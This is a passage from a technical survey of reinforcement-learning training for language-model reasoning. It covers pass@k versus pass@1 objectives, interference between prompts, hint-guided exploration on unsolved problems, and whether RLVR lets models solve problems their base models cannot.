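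*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) describes a method that could help separate the explanations. It sorts test problems by whether the earlier model solved them with one response, solved them only within K samples, or missed them entirely. The change in pass@1 then equals the gains on the last two groups minus the losses on the first. If the second stage only used variety the earlier model already had, nearly all its gains should be on problems that model had solved within K samples. Gains on missed problems would point to rarer solutions, transfer or new ability.

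Liu and colleagues tried this on logic questions with a different kind of training, fine-tuning models on correct answers to problems that the models had failed in one try but solved within eight. For Llama and Mistral models, a single answer then became as accurate as the best of two to four had been. So training can turn variety into single-answer accuracy. But the models also solved some test problems that their earlier samples had all missed, so even training on a model's own correct answers can help it solve problems that it didn't solve in a few samples.

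For the ByteDance models, K would have to be in the hundreds or more to catch rare solutions. Sorting the correct answers by approach before and after the second stage would show whether the model dropped approaches, kept them or added new ones. A third run could use pass@1 training for as many steps as the two stages together, with smaller updates on easy problems. This would show whether the set reward is needed.

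## Pass@k training on problems the model never solves

Yu's argument is strongest on problems where every sample fails. In January 2026, a group at Carnegie Mellon University tested pass@k training on problems chosen so that nearly every sample would fail. With a larger k, the model solved fewer of these problems than it did after ordinary training. This is evidence against using pass@k training to help when the model finds no correct solutions, though the way the group calculated the rewards may explain part of the drop.

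### Problems with no success in 128 tries

The group collected hard mathematics problems and kept those that Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not solve in any of 128 responses, each up to 32,000 tokens long. During training, the group sampled eight responses per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and counted the problem as solved if at least one was correct.

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.005 per try will still fail 128 times in a row 53% of the time. When the group sampled the problems again, the untrained model got 0.57% of answers right and solved 19 of the 256 problems (7.4%) within 16 tries. The test therefore includes problems the model solves very rarely, as well as any it can't solve at all. Ordinary GRPO on these problems alone raised pass@1 to 13.6% and pass@16 to 32.9%, so the model must have found first correct answers by chance fairly often during training.

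The group then trained with Walder and Karkhanis's reward transformation at several values of k. With larger k, the model solved fewer problems within eight tries and had a lower average reward. Pass@k training often lowers average reward, but it is supposed to raise something close to the share of problems solved within eight tries.

Two other ways of encouraging exploration also failed. With an entropy bonus, the randomness of the model's output grew out of control early in training and stayed high, while the model solved about as many problems as with ordinary training. The group also loosened GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that the model could learn more from a rare success. This also made the output more random, and the model again solved no more problems. The group thinks a single update is too small to teach the model a whole rare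 solution, and mostly makes it less sure of its usual tokens and more likely to write words such as "wait" and "maybe", which lead to still more random text.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

The Carnegie Mellon group gives two reasons why pass@k training failed. One is Yu's argument that no value of k can help if p is zero and nothing carries over from other problems. That is correct, but it applies equally to pass@1 training, so it can't explain why a larger k did worse.

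The other reason is that pass@k training gives failed responses a share of the credit, which narrows the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Whether it does depends on the numbers. Under Walder and Karkhanis's transformation, the gap for a group of eight is:

| Correct responses out of 8 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.143 | 0 |
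| 4 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |

With one success among n responses, the gap is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). It is widest when k is half of n, and it falls below its k = 1 value only when k equals n. Sharing credit therefore widens the gap for most values of k on hard problems, where a group rarely contains more than one success. On easier problems, it narrows the gap, as intended.

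When k = n, the gap disappears. With eight responses and k = 8, the only possible set is the whole group, so one correct response gives all eight a reward of 1. The Carnegie Mellon team drew eight responses per problem, gave k = 8 as its example of a high k, and fed the transformed rewards into standard GRPO training. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work submitted to ICLR 2026, describes GRPO as subtracting the group's average reward. With k = 8, that subtraction gives every response an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the verifier. Such a run is weak evidence about pass@k as an objective. At the same k, Tang and colleagues' leave-one-out advantage would have given a lone correct response the full credit of 1.

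For k = 2 or k = 4, the effect depends on how the training scales the rewards. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the gap. For any k below 8, a lone success and the failures in its group then get the same advantages as in ordinary GRPO, and k only determines which groups drop out of training, namely those with more than n − k successes. Without that division, the factor k/n matters. If the ordinary runs used the verifier's marks of 0 and 1 directly, their gap was 1, and any pass@k run would have had smaller rewards to learn from. But the optimisers commonly used for language models largely cancel such a constant factor. The shrinking gap is therefore a good explanation for k = 8 but not for smaller k.

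Walder and Karkhanis concluded the opposite, that a higher k lets a model solve "more and harder problems". But in their successful runs on ARC puzzles, they set k to only half the group size and used a different baseline. A fairer test on the Carnegie Mellon problems would set k to at most half the group size and use either Walder and Karkhanis's baseline or that of Takashiro and colleagues.

### When easy problems hold back hard ones

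The Carnegie Mellon group tested whether easier problems would help a model learn to solve hard ones by adding 256 problems that the untrained model solved about 30% of the time. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off lower, with pass@1 at 8.2%, compared with 13.6% after training on the hard problems alone. With about 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard problems ended at 2.2%.

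The group attributes this to ray interference, a term from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019). It occurs when improving on one task makes the model worse at another, and the model learns faster on tasks it already does well. Reinforcement learning usually meets the second condition because the model generates its own training data, so it has few successes to learn from on tasks where it rarely succeeds.

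Schaul and colleagues worked this out exactly for a policy that faces two situations and has two actions. Each situation needs a different action. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success, and u = p₁(1 − p₁) and v = p₂(1 − p₂), ordinary training changes them at these rates:

- p₁ changes at 2u² − uv;
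- p₂ changes at 2v² − uv.

Suppose p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.05. Then p₁ rises at a rate of 0.113 while p₂ falls at a rate of 0.007, so the policy gets worse at the hard task as it learns the easy one. Once it has mastered the easy task, p₂ is no longer pushed down, but it is now so small that learning restarts very slowly, and total performance stays flat for a long time. In versions with more tasks, Schaul and colleagues found a series of such plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The plateaus disappeared when they trained the policy directly on the correct actions, because it no longer had to find a success before learning from it.

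In theory, pass@k training should help here because it gives the hard task more weight. With the pass@8 prompt weights, p₂ in the example rises at 0.024, though p₁ now falls at 0.059. At p₁ = 0.5, ordinary training lowers p₂ whenever it is below about 0.15. Pass@8 weights reduce that threshold to about 0.001. The objective can therefore prevent this decline on tasks the policy sometimes solves, but not on a task it practically never solves. These figures also assume exact gradients. With only eight samples, the hard task often contributes nothing to an update, while the easy task affects the shared parameter nearly every time.

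To isolate the effect in a language model, the Carnegie Mellon group trained a model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it received no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed this down considerably. The model soon mastered the easy problem while its progress on the hard one stalled. An equally easy but related problem did much less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up learning or slowed it. The group judged relatedness by how similar the model's internal representations of the two problem texts were. Two problems can only illustrate the mechanism, but the group had matched the easy problems for difficulty, so difficulty doesn't explain why their effects differed.

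The result of the larger experiment might also be explained by less training on each hard problem. Adding 256 easy problems makes the hard ones half of the training set, and adding 1,000 makes them about a fifth, so in runs of equal length the model trains on each hard problem less often. But the early plateau suggests that interference also plays a part, because less training on the hard problems would slow progress without stopping it. Researchers who varied how such training divides its computing power found that drawing more responses per problem reduces interference, which also suggests that reduced training on the hard problems is not the full explanation.

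The earlier version of the Carnegie Mellon paper shows a similar pattern in a typical training run. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 tries fell at first and later rose, while the share it solved every time kept growing. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training.

### When easier problems help

A second test, on a different task, also found that rewarding sets of answers doesn't help when no answer succeeds, but its result on mixing in easier problems was the opposite of the first test's. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several branches lead out from a central point, and the model must give the route from the centre to the end of a specified branch. The hard version has ten branches of length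 ten.

One study compared ordinary training with a method that rewards the model when at least one of N responses is correct, and with two methods that give credit for individual steps. The model earned no reward under any of the four methods, even in runs of 1,000 steps or more, and solved none of the test problems. On a version with three branches of length three, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, the model learned the task with all four methods.

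On an intermediate version, with five branches of length five, ordinary training succeeded and the best-of-N method failed, apparently because it punished failures too harshly. When almost every response fails, the method's formula sharply lowers the probability of wrong responses, and the model began to repeat the same characters over and over. A stronger penalty on drift from the starting model prevented the repetition, but the model still didn't learn. Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nearly the opposite explanation for the failure of another method built to raise the same kind of score, which they said treated failures too gently.

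Giving credit for individual steps didn't work either. One method judges a step by continuing the response from that point many times and counting successes, but all the continuations failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a stronger model to write the continuations, one that could solve the hard version 65% or 85% of the time. About half the steps now earned credit, but the model being trained still made no progress and often began repeating itself.

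A model trained on an equal mix of five-branch and ten-branch graphs, with ordinary rewards and no change to the algorithm, solved about 85% of the hard graphs. A model trained only on the five-branch graphs never saw a hard graph in training, yet it went from no observed successes on them to solving about 65%.

Easier problems helped only if they taught the skill that the hard graphs required. When the easier graphs had two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Neither mixture helped with the hard graphs. This may explain the conflict with the mathematics experiments. The same search procedure solves all star graphs, and the version with five longer branches requires every part of it, whereas a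 competition problem that the model solves 30% of the time may require none of the skills needed for a much harder one.

### Starting from part of a human solution

In the Carnegie Mellon group's own remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), the model received the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and was told to continue from there. The group tried several openings and used the shortest one that led the untrained model to at least one correct answer. If none did, it used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Only half of the hard prompts included an opening, so the model also practised solving the problems alone. The verifier still marked only the final answer.

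The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, as percentages, on the hard training problems and two 2025 competitions. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT tournament, is the harder of the two. The models had no help in any of the tests.

| Training problems | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
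| Hard, with guidance | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| Hard with guidance, and 256 easy | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| Hard with guidance, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set by 10 to 15 points in all three comparisons. It also removed most of the harm from adding easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, pass@1 on the hard set was 14.0% with guidance and 2.2% without. The untrained model had failed all 128 attempts at every problem in this set, so guidance made many solutions that had been very rare, and possibly some new ones, easy for the model to reproduce.

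Most of the gain on AIME came from ordinary training with easy problems. Training with guidance and 256 easy problems raised pass@1 from 48.1% to 58.8% and pass@16 from 77.3% to 83.9%, but the same mixture without guidance reached 57.2% and 82.5%. Guidance made more difference on HMMT, where it raised pass@16 by 10 points when used with 1,000 easy problems. The model had never seen the HMMT problems, with or without hints.

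According to the group, practising with a hint helps even once the hint is gone because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a guided response restates and reworks parts of the human solution. The model learns to continue from positions that it can also reach on its own. To test this, the group told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the hint. The model then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it, as expected if this explanation is right.

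Training the model to copy human solutions worked far worse. Fine-tuning on complete solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard set and lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 to 33.9%, well below the untrained model's score. Fine-tuning on a short opening followed by the model's own correct continuation gave 5.1% on the hard set. The gains came from letting the model look for its own way to finish, from a starting point where it sometimes succeeded.

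Another method that adds partial solutions to training problems produced similar but smaller gains. For two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the number of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems unsolved after 32 tries fell from 29 to 23 in total, and both models still solved every problem they had solved before.

### Teacher solutions for a few problems

A curriculum method published in June 2026 needs outside help on only a few problems. It first samples 256 responses to each training problem and sorts the problems by how many tries the model needs. A stronger model then writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems, some that the model barely solves and some that it never solved. The model is fine-tuned on these solutions and then trained with ordinary verifier rewards. The cycle runs three times. The method uses pass@k as Yu recommends, to measure the model's current ability and not as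 a training objective.

The researchers tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH problems, where pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after ordinary training and 88.0% after the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary training raised pass@256 more than the curriculum did on both AIME 2025 and the MATH problems.

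Counted over all five models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem 256 times before training. After the curriculum, 226 of them had at least one success, and 38 problems went the other way. If the models hadn't changed, fresh samples would have produced about as many losses as gains, so luck can't account for most of the difference. (The counts for the Qwen models don't match the percentages reported for the same tests, so the exact numbers are uncertain.)

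A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, and training could have amplified solutions that rare. The comparison also combines the effects of the teacher's solutions, the selection of problems and the repeated rounds. A training run with the same problems and rounds but no teacher would show how much the teacher's solutions contributed.

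## How pass@k training can lower single-attempt accuracy

In all six of Walder and Karkhanis's comparisons on mathematics and code, models trained on pass@8 ended with a lower pass@1 than models trained on pass@1. On any single prompt, the gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 point the same way, so a small step that raises pass@8 on a prompt also raises pass@1 on it. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1*, explain how average pass@1 over many prompts can still fall. As in ray interference, a step that helps one prompt can hurt another because the model uses the same parameters for both. Pass@k training puts most of its weight on prompts the model rarely solves, and if helping those prompts hurts the others enough, average pass@1 falls.

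### How one prompt's gain becomes another's loss

Suppose training takes a small step of size η along the gradient of p(x), the success probability on prompt x. The success probability on another prompt x′ then changes by about

η · ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is computed by multiplying the two gradients component by component and adding up the results. Learning x also helps with x′ if the inner product is positive, but makes the model worse at x′ if it is negative, which Barakat and colleagues call negative interference between the two prompts.

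To see what a prompt does to the whole set, take the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient over all prompts. Barakat and colleagues call this the prompt's agreement score, a(x). It gives the rate at which a step for x alone would change average pass@1. A pass@k step combines the gradients of all prompts, each multiplied by its prompt weight w(x), so it changes average pass@1 at a rate equal to

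the average of w(x) · a(x).

In pass@1 training every weight is 1, and the average agreement equals the squared length of the average gradient. That can't be negative, so a small enough exact step never lowers pass@1. With the unequal weights of pass@k training, the weighted average can be negative, and when it is, a small step lowers pass@1.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and a two-parameter model. The average of the three gradients is (1, 1), so each prompt's agreement score is the sum of its gradient's two components.

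| Prompt | p | Gradient | Agreement | Weight, k = 2 | Weight, k = 4 | Weight, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.5 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average agreement | | | 2 | 0.93 | −0.43 | −1.21 |

The last row weights the agreement scores by the column's prompt weights. With k = 2, pass@1 still rises, but less than half as fast as with equal weights. With k = 4 or more, it falls. A pass@8 step of size 0.01 changes pass@1 from 0.80 to 0.74 on A, from 0.50 to 0.46 on B and from 0.10 to 0.16 on C. Average pass@1 drops from 46.7% to 45.5%, while average pass@8 rises from 86% to 92%, because eight tries are now more likely to solve C and still almost certain to solve A and B.

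A pass@1 step of the same size would instead raise A to 0.84 and B to 0.53 and lower C to 0.09. The prompts conflict under either objective, but which ones get worse depends on the objective. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite loss in ordinary training on mathematics. As the models learned some problems, they became less likely to produce correct solutions to others, and after about 300 steps pass@256 was lower than before training.

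Look-alike problems, such as the earlier pair in geometry, can conflict in this way. Suppose two of three such problems need coordinates and the third needs similar triangles. If the model uses coordinates with probability q on all three, its average pass@1 is (1 + q)/3, which is highest when it always uses coordinates. Pass@2 is highest at q = 2/3. Pass@2 training that starts from q = 0.9 therefore lowers q to 2/3, which raises pass@2 from 72% to 78% but lowers pass@1 from 63% to 56%. Here the loss lasts for as long as the model can't tell the problems apart.

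In a similar worked example from Barakat and colleagues, the policy barely distinguishes between two prompts with opposite answers, solving one 86% of the time and the other 10%. One large training step on pass@10 raised average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

### The threshold in k

Barakat and colleagues also prove that the two gradients must conflict once k is large enough, provided that the interfering prompts are the harder ones. Suppose that at least a share q of prompts have an agreement score of −m or lower, and that the model solves each of these with probability at most ε. Suppose it solves every other prompt with probability at least δ, where δ is larger than ε. The gradients then conflict for every k above

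1 + log[(1 − q)G² / (qm)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)],

where G² is an upper limit on any prompt's agreement score. The reason is that the weight of the harder prompts relative to the easier ones grows exponentially with k. Even a small group of interfering prompts therefore outweighs the rest eventually. In the example with prompts A, B and C, q is 1/3, m is 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and the highest agreement score is 4. The formula gives 4.5, so it guarantees a conflict from k = 5, although the conflict actually begins at k = 4.

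If the interfering prompts are instead the easier ones, a larger k reduces their weight and brings the two gradients closer. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold, and their measurements on code give some reason to doubt it. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on HumanEval, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered negatively, and with Llama 3.1 8B on 60 problems from MBPP, 23.3% did. They list the five strongest negative pairs for each model. In nine of these ten pairs, the model solved both problems more than two-thirds of the time.

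But some of these large inner products must be mostly noise. In two of the HumanEval pairs, the model solved both problems in every sample. When a success probability is almost 1, no small change to the model can raise it much, so its true gradient is close to zero.

### Gradients measured on MATH problems

To test whether hard prompts pull against the average, Barakat and colleagues drew 32 responses per problem from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), one based on Llama 8B and the other on Qwen 7B. From a sample of 2,000 MATH problems, they kept only the very hard and the very easy ones. For Llama, they kept 86 problems with a success rate below 10% and 464 with a rate above 85%. For Qwen, they kept 29 problems below 5% and 627 above 85%.

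The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. Applying the pass@k weights changed the average agreement from +0.0028 to −0.0011 for Llama and from +0.030 to −0.274 for Qwen. For Llama, the weighted average was negative at every combination of cut-offs tested. The unweighted average can't be negative, so only the change of sign is informative.

The hard problems had weights more than 10²⁸ times those of the easy ones because of the large k and the selection of problems. The weights on the hard problems, about 12, 4 and 1, match those for k = 32 and one, two or three correct responses out of 32. At k = 8, a problem solved once in 32 tries would still have about 1.7 million times the weight of one solved 28 times. In both cases, the pass@k gradient comes almost entirely from the hard problems.

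The selection matters more than the size of the ratio. It removed every problem of middling difficulty, even though such problems can have a real influence on pass@8 training. At p = 0.3, for instance, the pass@8 weight is still 0.66. Easy problems also made up 84% of the Llama set and 96% of the Qwen set, so the average gradient already came mostly from them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* adds that easy problems tend to have larger gradients, which increases their share further. Barakat and colleagues also measured gradients only in the model's last hidden layer, and the other layers might show less conflict.

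### Five runs of pass@8 training

A later revision of the paper adds a training experiment without these restrictions. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps and repeated this five times, each time with a different random selection of 2,000 MATH problems. They updated 2.6 million added parameters and left the original model fixed. At five points in each run, they drew 32 responses to each of 500 problems that the model hadn't trained on, and used the same responses to estimate both gradients. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict.

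| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.4, both with a 95% margin of error of about half a point. The trade-off got worse over time. In the first 250 steps, the model gained 1.2 points on pass@8 and lost 0.9 on pass@1. In the last 250, it gained 0.4 and lost 1.5, while the angle between the gradients widened.

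The negative cosines are probably not an artefact of noise. Both gradients are estimated from the same responses, so each problem's estimate is partly multiplied by itself, which can only push the cosine up. But without a matched run trained on pass@1, we can't tell how much of the drop in pass@1, if any, comes from the training set-up, such as the repeated use of only 2,000 problems. As Barakat and colleagues point out, the experiment also covers just one small model, one benchmark and one value of k. Their theory describes a single small step from a given policy, so it doesn't rule out pass@1 recovering later in training.

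### A smaller gain or a real loss

Most reports of lower pass@1 after pass@k training compare two trained models, which can differ in pass@1 without conflicting gradients. In the example with prompts A, B and C, pass@2 training also raises pass@1, but more slowly than pass@1 training does. Slower improvement could also explain Walder and Karkhanis's six comparisons and the result in *OrderGrad* (2026) that raising k from 4 to 6 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256 on Qwen3-4B-Base. In Barakat and colleagues' run, by contrast, the model became less accurate than it had been before training.

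*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two cases. It derives the best policy for pass@k when training also penalises drift from the starting model. This policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(w/β), where β is the strength of the penalty and w is the prompt weight at the final success rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The calculation treats each prompt separately, as if prompts shared no parameters.

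Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model solves one prompt 80% of the time and another 10% of the time. These are the best policies:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Trained on pass@1 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Trained on pass@8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Training on pass@8 leaves accuracy on the easy prompt essentially unchanged and raises it less on the hard prompt than pass@1 training does, because the prompt weight drops below 1 once p passes 0.26. Pass@1 still ends above its starting value. This is always true when prompts don't interact, since multiplying the probability of correct responses by a factor above 1 can't make them less likely. Prompt weights alone can therefore explain a smaller gain, but a drop below the starting model needs another cause, such as interference through shared parameters or noisy updates.

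In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, models trained on MATH with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less single-attempt accuracy on the 2026 AIME than models trained with k = 1, but did better when allowed many attempts.

Favouring hard prompts doesn't have to lower pass@1. The objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which blends pass@k over many values of k, gave a higher pass@1 than plain pass@1 training and beat PKPO at every number of attempts tested. Its exact form weights prompts by 1/p, so C would get 8 times the weight of A, compared with about 37,000 times under pass@8. With 1/p weights, the average agreement in the three-prompt example is +0.33 and pass@1 rises, because the extra weight on C is small enough that A and B still affect the result.

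Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on logic questions that a model solved only with repeated tries, leaving out easy problems, and still got a net gain. Compared with training on a random mix of solved questions, Llama 3.1 8B failed more of the test questions it had previously answered correctly, but it corrected more of its earlier failures. Its single-answer accuracy on one benchmark rose from 50.3% to 62.6%, compared with 60.3% for the random mix. This was supervised training on correct answers, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports much less interference between tasks in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and attributes this to the advantages, which cancel whatever the responses in a group have in common. It compares whole tasks, though, so prompts within one task may still conflict.

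Barakat and colleagues suggest three remedies: capping the prompt weights, giving less weight to prompts with negative agreement, and blocking the part of an update that would lower pass@1. They haven't tested any of these in training. Walder and Karkhanis switched from k = 8 to k = 1 partway through training, a simpler option that has worked in one experiment.

### A new direction, but not a search

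Yu's statement that pass@k supplies no new direction is true for each prompt separately but false for a whole training set. In Barakat and colleagues' run, the pass@k and single-attempt gradients were almost at right angles before the first step, and the angle was about 104° by the end. Noise pulls such estimates towards 90°, so the first figure may overstate the difference. Pass@k training moves the model towards solving prompts it rarely solves and away from making its usual successes more reliable.

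But each prompt's contribution still comes from correct responses the model has sampled. The hard problems in the MATH measurements had all been solved at least once in 32 tries. Matrenok and colleagues' best policy also keeps all correct responses to a prompt in the same proportions as in the starting model, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

The change of direction doesn't depend on sampling sets of answers, either. Matrenok and colleagues estimated each prompt's success rate once, before training, used it to scale the prompt's reward, and then trained with a single new response per prompt. On the hardest MATH problems, this matched PKPO with k = 2 and k = 4. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they ran PKPO with groups of only k responses, where its signal is noisiest. Still, the result suggests that much of the effect of pass@k training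 comes from changing which problems the model learns from.

Pass@k training's emphasis on rarely solved problems could help the model solve new ones through transfer. If unsolved problems have more in common with rarely solved problems than with easy ones, pass@k training would reach some of them sooner than pass@1 training. Barakat and colleagues' agreement scores can't test this because they compare each problem with the average, not with the problems the model has yet to solve.

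## Whether trained models solve problems that the base model cannot

Researchers have argued since April 2025 about whether reinforcement learning lets a language model solve problems it could not solve before. The dispute is one reason people began to train on pass@k. Nearly all the evidence comes from models trained on pass@1, so it mostly shows what ordinary training does to rare solutions. Only a few of the experiments show whether training on pass@k does better.

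### Curves that cross

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). (Yue, of Tsinghua University, is not the Yu who argued against training on pass@k.) Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, most of which other groups had released. The mathematics models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison also covered programming and problems with images. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, and on some tests each model had up to 1,024 tries per problem.

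The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 competition problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling.

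Curves can cross like this when training makes some problems much easier for the model and others harder. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of samples, and the trained model solves the first in 50% and the second in 0.1%. Training raises average pass@1 from 2% to 25% but lowers average pass@256 from 99% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new ones. Given enough tries, the base model also solved nearly every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. The paper received a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

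They also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new to the base model. For two AIME problems, they computed the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability, on average, to the tokens in a text. The base model's perplexity on these responses was about as low as on its own more typical ones.

Perplexity is weak evidence about new ideas, because it averages over tokens and so can hide a rare step. If the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token response a one-in-a-million probability and the other tokens ordinary probabilities, it would almost never write that response, but the decisive token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

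Neither sampling temperature nor the number of training samples fully explains why the base model overtakes the trained model at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap. Drawing 32 samples per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. A model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, which fits the gains from guided training on unsolved problems.

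### Lucky guesses

One correct answer in a thousand tries may not mean much if the answers are easy to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of problems at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses inflate the base models' scores at large k.

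CoT-Pass@K is a stricter measure than pass@k because it counts a sample as correct only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are right. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, but with the number of fully correct samples in place of the number of correct answers. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers who proposed the measure read some of the disputed cases.

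DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with it at large K, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier tests, and none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and answers that aren't whole numbers.

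Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing, and read solutions by hand. Among the AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved in under 5% of samples, five of six had at least one sound solution, leaving out an ambiguous case. For the trained model, it was four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the base model's success, but six problems are too few to show how much it explains.

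The automatic judge covers far more solutions but makes mistakes, and a large K magnifies their effect. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning 50 times in 1,024 tries, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad reasoning, the problem has about a 40% chance of being counted as solved. Such mistakes favour a model that guesses a lot. The judge can also reject sound but untidy reasoning, which favours the trained model because it writes more cleanly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge is a key limitation.

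Rewarding only answers can improve reasoning because correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 10% of a model's samples reason correctly and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 5% of the badly reasoned samples reach it by luck. Then 13.5% of all samples are right, and a third of those are lucky. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, subtracting the mean reward gives correct reasoning an average of 0.9 − 0.135 = 0.765 and bad reasoning 0.05 − 0.135 = −0.085, so correct reasoning becomes more common. This works only on reasoning the model already samples, so it doesn't explain how a model could discover new reasoning. The improvement is also incomplete in practice. On training questions that the model had learned to answer almost every time, typically only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct reasoning.

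Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Wen and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter trained model AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues had tested other models on code and found that the starting model overtook the trained one when given enough tries. Guessing can't explain that disagreement, so whether the starting model overtakes the trained one must depend on the model, its training or the problems.

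### Training on problems that are already solved

Pass@256 can fall overall even when the model has learned to solve some new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems. They argue that ordinary training focuses mostly on problems where pass@256 has little or no room to rise, and that it damages other solutions in the process.

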